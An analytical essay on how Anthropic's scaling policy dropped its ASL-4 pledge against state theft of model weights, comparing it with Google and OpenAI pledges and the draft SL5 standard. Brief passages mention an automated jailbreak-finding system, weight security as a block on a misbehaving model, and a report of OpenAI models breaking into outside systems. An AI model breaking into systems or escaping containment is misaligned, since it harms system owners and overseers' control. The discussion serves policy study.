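Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to defend against states once its models became more capable. If a model reached AI R&D-5, the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in how fast AI systems scale, the policy required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which Anthropic described as protection against theft of the weights by "state-level adversaries". Anthropic expected that it might need something stronger. For the other threshold, CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to a state weapons programme, Anthropic wrote only that it expected to need ASL-4.

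Anthropic never specified what ASL-4 involved. In version 2.2, it left the details to "a future update" and committed to describing the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that needed them. It had once set an earlier deadline for part of that work, promising to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. According to its changelog, Anthropic dropped that commitment in March 2025 because capability thresholds don't naturally fall into levels.

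A reader of version 2.2 could guess that ASL-4 would cover the attackers that ASL-3 left out, such as a state that recruits one of Anthropic's engineers. But "state-level adversaries" could mean a leading intelligence service running an ordinary operation or the same service pursuing its highest priority, and RAND's scale has a separate level of defence for each.

Anthropic described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For ASL-3, it also set out what it would do if it couldn't meet the standard immediately. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measure worked, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. Anthropic wrote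 no such steps for ASL-4, though the general commitment would have applied.

Anthropic set out in a footnote when it could lower its safeguards, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how this condition broadened. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to regulate. If a rival had been about to reach AI R&D-5 with defences that could stop only criminals, Anthropic could therefore have settled for less than ASL-4 without breaking its policy.

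### What replaced ASL-4

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that a developer that paused alone might only let less careful ones set the pace. It put protection against states in the recommendations. Once a model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, its developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by "top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to RAND's SL4.

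SL4 seems low for a model that could automate AI research, which would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to withstand. Anthropic's wording allows for more than SL4, because developers are supposed to match their security to the strongest plausible attacker.

Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". That still includes states, since few others could fit the description. But the company has promised only to study how to stop them, and the research can succeed without making the weights harder to steal.

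The change is larger for weapons. Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme. Under version 3.0, if a model helps expert teams create novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic itself commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. ASL-3 was never meant to stop a state that targeted the company. If a state stole such a model, the theft would not show that Anthropic had broken its own commitments, although the industry recommendation at this threshold also mentions SL4.

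### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic added three commitments to do more than its basic plan in certain situations. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development until it has one or loses its lead |
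| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay development until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

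These commitments leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and one rival each have a model that can replace their researchers, and the rival's security could stop criminals but not spies. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead. The second doesn't apply because the rival is poorly protected, and the rival has no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy under the third. Anthropic could then continue development with security that a state could defeat. Anthropic said the reason for the rewrite was the possibility of a race in which some developers had weak safeguards, which it wrote had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

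The second commitment requires strong evidence that all of Anthropic's competitors could resist a state, which Anthropic would rarely have because developers keep the details of their defences secret. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applied and would have to use its best judgement.

A cloud company that designs its own chips and runs its own data centres might reach SL4 for much less than a developer that rents computers. Anthropic could then decline to match that level of security under the third commitment because its own costs would be higher.

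### Rivals that no longer count as thieves

For the AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Unusually, it exempts those inside one, who "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

The reasoning seems to be that a thief inside the regime would have to handle the stolen model as safely as its owner did. If two American companies had to meet the same enforced rules on testing and misuse, one stealing the other's model would be a serious commercial crime but would add little to the risk of catastrophe. This reverses part of the old ASL-3 list, which put corporate espionage teams in scope.

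The exemption could also lower the level of defence Anthropic recommends. If a regime covered every major AI power, the strongest attacker outside it might be a small state or a criminal group, and a developer might need less than SL4. If China stayed outside the regime, developers in other countries would still have to plan for attacks by Chinese intelligence services.

However, a regime that binds a company may not bind its home country's intelligence service. An American developer could follow every safety rule while an American agency stole a foreign competitor's model for military use, or the other way round. Anthropic refers only to "actors", which may or may not include governments. The regime would also have to be credible enough for members to trust one another not to misuse stolen models in secret, but a member willing to steal weights has already shown some willingness to cheat.

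### What GovAI thinks Anthropic weakened

Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments but did not lower its existing protections. They count moving SL4 into the industry recommendations as a weakening. They also point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the rewritten policy, it begins from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its competitors strengthen theirs.

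That summarizes the controls well, but it is less complete on attackers because the rewrite also removed the list of groups that ASL-3 had to stop.

Williams and Freund were at first most troubled by the loss of the implied promise to pause. They thought breaking such a promise would have drawn heavy public criticism, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would draw less. They were less concerned about this than some other critics, because of the footnote and because they had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause. On balance, they preferred an openly weaker policy to one the company would not follow. They also worried that other developers might copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that came with them.

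They note that ASL-4 was never clearly defined, which limits how much its removal can have weakened protection. Still, a pledge to stop state attackers gave employees and outsiders a standard to hold the company to, even if they would have had to argue about the details.

### Changes from version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It kept the SL4 recommendation but changed both thresholds connected with it.

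In version 3.1, released on April 2, Anthropic clarified that the research threshold referred to the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. A tool that made each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily meet it, since doubling the input to research might not double the results. Anthropic also said it could still pause development even where the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2, released on April 29, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments and approve the reviewers.

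Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, on May 26, rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts. A model now meets it if it can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model could speed up that team's work considerably and remain below the new threshold if the team still needed the specialist. The new threshold is lower in another respect, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one required damage "far beyond" that.

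Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and revised the research threshold again. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a major reason. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research.

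Anthropic counts the speed of progress as doubled when two years of progress take place in one. If a model's "effective" scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). But suppose a shortage of chips would have cut yearly growth to 3-fold, and research by AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress compared with what would have happened without it, since 9 is 3 × 3, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic confirmed that such a case would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI.

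That works as a warning of runaway progress but less well as a trigger for security measures. A state that stole the model in this example could perhaps double the speed of its own AI research. But a thief's gain depends on what the model can do for the thief, regardless of whether the developer's own progress has sped up. The other test, whether the model can replace all the researchers, comes closer to measuring that gain.

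### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but it promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old versions, so outsiders can see how the work on defending against the best-resourced attackers has gone.

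In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to choose one to three moonshot projects by April 1. Candidates included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a trial in which even researchers could use models only through an interface, without direct access to the weights. Anthropic chose two. One was a small prototype of its main work under extreme security, with isolated networks and only a few limited remote connections. The other was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs to show which weights produced them.

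The first project is directly relevant to preventing theft, since RAND's SL5 includes keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. The second would mainly expose tampering. If a spy secretly replaced a model with an altered one, the outputs would no longer match what the approved weights would produce. The second project wouldn't stop the spy from copying the original.

Anthropic originally set a deadline of May 15 to finish an inventory of what isolation would require. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 so that the same staff could work on a broader goal called "Leveling up across the board", which it thought would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If both estimates are right, the model that most needs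 protection from states could be built before the isolated network is ready.

By October 19, Anthropic was more positive, reporting that it had broadly achieved the substance of the first project. It had built trial environments, run work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and begun using some of the necessary controls. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not concentrated on the physical security in the original plan. It had also completed the signing project and now signed all of its internal model traffic. The signing system had caught one rare, harmless fault.

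This is progress, and unlike ASL-4 it involves working systems, but it doesn't amount to defence against states. Running a model on an isolated network is also easier than training one there, because training requires researchers to experiment and move code in and out. Anthropic did not report how well the trial environments withstood attack.

Another goal Anthropic completed was to find weaknesses in its filters before "state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams did. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and tested it on eight questions about biological weapons, against three generations of filters. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best submission from the people Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. The system took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months. Finding jailbreaks first makes it harder for a state to misuse Claude through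 Anthropic's own service, but a state that had stolen the weights would not face those filters.

### How the top-tier pledges compare

The table sets Anthropic's old and new policies beside the pledges that Google and OpenAI make for their most capable models.

| Policy | Trigger | Level of defence | Conditions | If defences fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | Model dramatically accelerates AI scaling | At least ASL-4, against state-level theft | Could relax if a rival passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No training or deployment |
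| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Model could replace all researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Research on the best-resourced attackers; SL4 only recommended | A strong safety argument is compulsory only with a clear lead; match competitors if all have strong safeguards | Delay in those two cases; otherwise disclosure |
| Google 3.1 (2026) | Model automates any team improving AI, at similar cost | SL4 recommended | Other security may be adequate; whole field should follow | Google does not accept the risk of further development or deployment |
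| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | Critical capability | A Critical standard that names no attacker | OpenAI sets the standard | Development halts |

Google's recommendation is the closest remaining counterpart to ASL-4, because it ties a capability trigger to a security level designed for state attackers and to a decision about whether to proceed. But Google can decide that less security is adequate. OpenAI's pledge carries the firmest consequence, though it is the vaguest about the level of defence required. Anthropic's trigger could come earlier than Google's if a model did all the research at four times the cost of human staff. That model would cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would probably not count as similar in cost under Google's.

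"Disclosure" in the table refers to the Risk Reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In them, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. If it justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. An outside reviewer must also examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic would therefore have to discuss any gap between its security and SL4, but it could still go ahead.

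### Whether any trigger has been reached

OpenAI's model Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity in September 2026. Because the Critical standard does not name an attacker, OpenAI could release the model without stating whether a state could steal it.

At Anthropic, the same abilities would not have required stronger security on their own. The company had never set a threshold for cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of its policy no longer mentioned them.

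The evidence on automated AI research is less clear. In February 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, its entry-level researcher threshold, and so well below the threshold that required ASL-4. Anthropic has since replaced both thresholds. Its August 2026 Risk Report covers Mythos 5 and a system it calls "Model 2", and describes the revised thresholds for research and weapons. The report also lists weight security among the measures that can block a misbehaving model inside the company, so these defences must now also work against the models themselves.

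In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones. This suggests he didn't think this had already happened, though he wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

The companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a trigger. A strict pledge gives them a reason to decide that they haven't, because reaching one would require expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite. Under version 3.4, declaring that a threshold has been crossed places a smaller burden on Anthropic, so the company should find it easier to be candid, but the declaration also does less to protect the model.

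Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The delay, from November to January, was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably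 it acts as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including moving a significant number of researchers from model capabilities to alignment and safety.

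In effect, Anthropic applied a deferred pledge that it had not published in advance, under which the start of training for a new generation of models triggered a delay. Version 3.4 permitted the delay but probably did not require it, since a delay is compulsory only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every competitor has strong safeguards. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to establish.

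In the passage on the delay, Amodei didn't say which attackers he had in mind, so "a higher standard" could mean better protection against criminals, dishonest employees or a foreign intelligence service. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and stealing a model would be one way for such a state to catch up. He also wrote that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A successful theft could eliminate that whole lead at once, so a six-week delay would be worth it if it prevented one.

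Six weeks is probably too short to build a defence against states from scratch. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could isolate its networks within a year or two. Six weeks might be enough to finish controls that it was already putting in place in October. Without a named attacker or security level, outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether a state could still defeat the new standard.

In the same essay, Amodei also called for governments to impose delays of this kind by "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His proposal closely resembles the rule Anthropic applied to itself until February, except that it would bind every developer.

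## Arguments that defending against states is beyond a private company

Anthropic turned its pledge to resist state-level thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry, arguing that one company might be unable to keep such a pledge and would fall behind less careful rivals if it tried. A developer could also argue that strict security costs too much, or that protecting companies from foreign spies is the government's job. Most of these arguments support a weaker conclusion than permanently excluding states from the attackers a developer must defend against.

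### Feasibility and the RAND quotation

The feasibility argument is that a leading intelligence service can defeat any defence a company can build alone. On this view, a company's policy should leave such services out because a company shouldn't promise what it can't deliver. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it supported the first claim by citing RAND's 2024 report, writing that RAND's SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

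RAND did write that, and Anthropic correctly described SL5 as the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. But "currently" referred to 2024, nearly two years earlier. RAND also expected developers to need government help to implement the full set of SL5 measures, so a company may still be able to adopt many of them alone.

A bigger problem is that RAND made no such statement about SL4, the level designed to stop most standard operations by leading state services. Williams and Freund treat SL4 as the counterpart of ASL-4, Anthropic's abandoned standard for resisting states. The quotation is therefore good evidence that companies couldn't stop a state's highest-priority operations in 2024, but weak evidence that Anthropic couldn't have kept a promise to meet SL4. Anthropic used it only to illustrate the scale of the challenge, but a reader could easily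 conclude that RAND had ruled out any defence against states.

Anthropic gets more support from another point in RAND's discussion of SL5, that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against "a determined and capable state actor". That description fits many attackers below the top class. But RAND's SL4 controls already go beyond standard practice. They include confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip during processing. RAND considered this feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024. Even for SL5, RAND avoided measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, though it expected some of the work to take years.

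Anthropic's experience may be better evidence that SL4 is hard. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, has emphasised how much effort ASL-3 took. If defending against criminals was that demanding, defending against intelligence services would take much longer. Karnofsky works for a company that benefits from easier requirements, but he knows its defences far better than outsiders do.

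The second step of the argument also has a gap, because a company that can't protect a model from a state can decide not to build it, as Anthropic's earlier policy required in principle. Being unable to protect the model is a reason to leave states out only if the company builds it anyway. To justify building it, the company has to show that stopping alone would do more harm than good, which is the collective-action argument.

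### What the draft SL5 standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for SL5 in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for their contributions, which doesn't mean that they endorse it.

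The draft assumes RAND's strongest class of attack, OC5. Besides weights, developers must protect research that would help someone build a similar model, data that an attacker could poison before it reaches the model, and outputs that an attacker could use to train a copy. The draft is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research.

| Area | Main requirements | What remains uncertain |
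|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights stay in sealed "enclaves", each within one facility | Whether encrypted long-distance links between sites can resist a state |
| Buildings | Rooms that follow US government standards for handling secret intelligence | Whether a company's own certification means as much as a government's |
| Chips | Processors that run only approved code and shut the rest of the computer out of their memory | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
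| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, depending on access | Whether private vetting is good enough |
| Supplies and data | Inspection of hardware; quarantine and screening for all outside data | Whether screening can catch data that a skilled attacker has planted |

Under the network rules, researchers could still experiment on the wider isolated network, but nobody could write code interactively inside an enclave. Code would have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it ran there. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if other defences failed, and anything too large for the limit would have to leave on encrypted drives. This would seriously hinder training one model across several data centres, which normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry drives between sites once a day, but they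 call this speculative and accept that such training may be infeasible.

The rooms would have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Shielded enclosures would cut the power of the machines' stray radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of its original level, so that an eavesdropper couldn't reconstruct what the machines were processing.

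Vetting may be the hardest part for a company to do alone. The draft requires a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, with new checks every 13 months for people in the most sensitive jobs. But a company can consult only sources legally open to private firms, so it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The draft lists three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers.

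Solutions to other problems depend on chipmakers and researchers. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection still relies partly on the computer's main processor, and the commercial designs aren't meant to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. Detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem, and the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

Although the draft is a design and can't show that a finished facility would withstand an attack, it does show that developers have plenty to do before SL5 becomes possible. Chip features take years to develop and companies can't add them afterwards, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, about a year before the earlier of the task force's target dates.

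### The cost of strict isolation

A developer could think that defending against states is possible but not worthwhile. Strict isolation slows research and product work, which reduces the company's income and delays the benefits of its models. If those losses exceed the harm that better security would prevent, the company should accept weaker security.

RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such costs. Some thought the weights could never be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought limiting outgoing data would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work,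 while others thought it would be harmful and wouldn't stop thieves.

Anthropic tried to measure the cost in its trial environments, but its October update gives no figure.

If isolation slowed research by 20 percent, for example, a year's work would take 15 months. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a three-month delay could erase a developer's lead over domestic rivals.

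When the rival is a foreign state that might steal the model, isolation delays the company but can also protect its lead. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months, a theft would eliminate it, and the chance of a theft without isolation is 50 percent. The expected lead is then 4.5 months. Isolation that takes three months leaves a lead of six, so it increases the expected lead only if it reduces the chance of theft below 25 percent (6 × 0.75 = 4.5). If isolation took six weeks, a reduction to just below 40 percent would be enough (7.5 × 0.6 = 4.5). If the original chance was less than one in three, a three-month delay would reduce the expected lead even if isolation prevented all theft.

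This calculation probably overstates what a thief gains, since stolen weights don't come with the staff and computers needed to build the next model. But it leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to other people. A company that considers only its own lead will therefore tend to spend too little on security.

A developer can reduce the cost by isolating only its most dangerous models. RAND also thought its copy-resistant interfaces would ease the conflict over access. Thiergart and colleagues expect models that automate research to provide more value inside the company than to customers, and internal work is easier to isolate.

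However, isolating the research copy of a model does little good if the company also serves the model to customers from less protected machines, because a thief can steal the copy on those machines instead. RAND called for special hardware to protect these production copies. Until such hardware exists, a developer that wants full protection against a state may have to keep its best model off the market, which could cost far more than slower research.

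Spending on isolation also competes with other security work. Anthropic's safety roadmap describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and in May the company postponed its isolation project to work on many smaller weaknesses. That was sensible if those weaknesses would have let criminals in, but fixing them won't stop a state that can find another way in.

### Losing ground to less careful rivals

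Anthropic relied most on the collective-action argument. Version 3 starts from the premise that the overall risk from AI depends on what many developers do. If one company slows down to secure its models, less careful companies take the lead, and the world may end up in more danger. The careful company would also lose influence and, as Williams and Freund report, its "ability to do safety research".

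In its announcement, Anthropic said that a company that stopped couldn't count on others to follow, because governments had been slow to act on AI safety, especially in the United States. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to stop.

Events in 2026 show that leading companies can tolerate short delays. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its models broke into outside systems, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing even though both would prefer that everyone slowed down. Yet both companies slowed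 down without an agreement, and Anthropic did so again in November. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. A company that stopped until it reached SL5 might lose years.

The argument fits security less well than it fits many other safety measures. When a developer spends months making its model refuse dangerous requests, much of the benefit goes to the public. Better security also protects the developer's own investment and its lead over competitors. A company that neglects security to stay ahead of reckless developers may end up supplying those developers with its model, because a state that steals the weights could pass them to its own AI companies.

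One developer's security does little to keep a capability away from a state that can steal a similar model elsewhere. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has a 30 percent chance of losing its model to a given state, independently of the others. The chance that the state gets at least one is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). If one developer reduces its own risk to 5 percent, the overall chance falls only to 53 percent. If all three do, it falls to 14 percent. A state that failed at one developer would probably try harder at the other two, so the first developer's effort would lower the overall chance even less.

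The result changes if one developer is clearly ahead, because the state can then get the best model only from that company. Better security there reduces the chance that the state steals it from 30 percent to 5 percent. The collective-action argument is therefore strong when developers are evenly matched but weak when one leads, unless securing the model takes so long that a careless rival overtakes the leader. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this in its conditional promise to delay development when the company has a clear lead.

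Williams and Freund think that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it had by March 2026. They quote Karnofsky's view that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic may be right not to rely on new laws for that reason, but it should still ask for them, since a company that says it can't act alone has few other ways to make its models safe from states.

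Anthropic has pushed harder for regulation since March, which weakens the criticism made then. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that earlier policy steps had seemed like all that was possible but were "not enough". In a policy framework, Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passes a rigorous federal regime. By January 15, 2027, the company plans either to publish proposals for governing the pace of AI development or to explain why it hasn't. But the argument requires a specific rule that makes all comparable developers protect their weights from nation-states, and general support for regulation doesn't guarantee one. Amodei's November proposal to block training when security falls behind comes closer to such a rule.

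A national law can't bind foreign developers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary. A national law could achieve more for weight security alone. It would stop American companies from gaining on one another by neglecting security, and the delay it caused would help prevent foreign states from closing the gap through theft.

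### Whether defence against spies is the government's task

One argument is that a developer owes the public reasonable protection against ordinary thieves, and that the government should handle the rest, including states. Governments normally deal with foreign armies and intelligence services, and a company can't lawfully intercept a foreign service's messages, arrest its agents or threaten retaliation. US rules exempt nuclear plants from defending against enemy states on similar grounds.

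OpenAI made a related argument in a June 2026 report, writing that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards for AI (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This leaves open who should defend against state spies, because a government setting the rules could decide that developers must do most of that work themselves.

Developers also differ from most companies that spies attack. They choose to build something a state may badly want, they profit from it, and its theft could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. They also control the most important defences. A government can warn a developer about a hacking group, but the developer decides which engineers can access the model's weights and how fast data can leave its servers. Amodei has written that the risks of AI depend on "the people who build it, and the societies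 that govern it", which suggests a shared duty.

If the government doesn't do its part, a developer has little reason under this argument to carry on as before. A chemical plant in a town without a fire brigade has more reason to install sprinklers, and perhaps to store fewer chemicals. Similarly, a developer without government protection could strengthen its own defences or hold back the models a state would most want to steal.

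By mid-2026, American developers had some official help, mainly ways to exchange information. Meserole (2026) described these to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June, in *The AI Security Landscape*. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many developers have voluntary channels with the government, including with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The forum's members also share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

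Meserole told Congress that using these channels better would work faster than creating new institutions. The forum doesn't lobby for particular laws, but Meserole said companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish information they had given it voluntarily.

These requests are modest compared with what defending against states would require. Much of the testimony is about telling policymakers what new models can do, but a developer facing a foreign intelligence service needs information from the government, such as a warning that one of its engineers is meeting an intelligence officer. Meserole mentioned penetration testing, in which friendly hackers attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, as an established practice for developers and didn't ask the government to do it. The testimony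 doesn't cover government vetting of staff, though Thiergart and colleagues had called it a major open question three months earlier.

AI companies and the US government can clearly work together closely. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to help with offensive cyber operations, though in that case the company was helping the agency. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The order could keep some foreign spies from using those models, but it didn't give the company any new way to protect its weights.

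Government help is also risky because the government may want the model. RAND warned that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home. If such a service vetted a developer's staff and inspected its servers, it would learn how to steal the model.

### What each argument can justify

An argument can support leaving states out of a policy permanently, postponing the promise to resist them, or sharing the work of defending against them with a government. The table shows the strongest conclusion each argument supports if its premises are true.

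| Argument | Most it supports | When it no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Postponing a promise to stop top-priority state operations, while preparing for it | When the missing chips, buildings and vetting exist |
| Cost | Postponing strict isolation, or limiting it to the most dangerous models | When the expected harm from theft exceeds the cost |
| Collective action | Postponing a promise until comparable rivals must make it too, while pressing for a common rule | When such a rule exists, or when the developer has a secure lead |
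| Responsibility | Sharing the burden, with the government providing intelligence and vetting | When the government doesn't provide them |

A developer that postpones defending against states still has work to do now. If it argues that the defense is not yet feasible, it should already be ordering secure chips and planning its buildings, because otherwise its own delay will keep it from meeting the promise. A developer that argues the defense costs too much should estimate the cost and update the estimate as its models become more valuable to a thief.

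Permanently excluding state attackers requires a stronger premise. Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, a developer can reasonably refuse to promise protection against those operations, but would still need another reason to exclude the ordinary state operations that SL4 addresses. Anthropic's argument that states gain little from a model could justify a broader exclusion, but only while that remains true of the model.

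The defences a developer already needs against criminals should also stop the simplest targeted attacks by states, so none of these arguments about difficulty or cost justifies excluding all such attacks.

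## How outside reviewers have judged the commitments

Reviewers fault a developer's security commitments when the policy leaves out attackers who will target the model, when the company doesn't follow the policy, or when outsiders can't tell whether it does. Each fault needs a different remedy. A developer that keeps its promise to stop criminals still needs a broader promise if an intelligence service wants its model. One that promises to stop everyone but lets half its staff copy the weights needs better security. If outsiders can't tell how well the weights are protected, the company needs an inspection.

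Most reviewers read only what companies publish. METR used this material to count the frameworks that address weight security, Williams and Freund used it to analyse Anthropic's rewrite, and Wang and colleagues used it to study the White House commitments. Reviewers can tell from published material that a policy omits an attacker, but not whether the defences work.

### Scores for published policies

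The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are based only on the frameworks, not on internal records or other company publications. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent; the median was 18 percent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

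The overall scores cover topics from identifying risks to the role of the board, and only a few criteria concern security. One measures how clearly a framework defines the security a model needs at each capability level. G42 scored 90 percent on it, with a framework meant to keep weights from criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write that framework. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75 percent. OpenAI scored lowest, with 10 percent, because it didn't define how much security was enough. Anthropic lost marks for never defining ASL-4.

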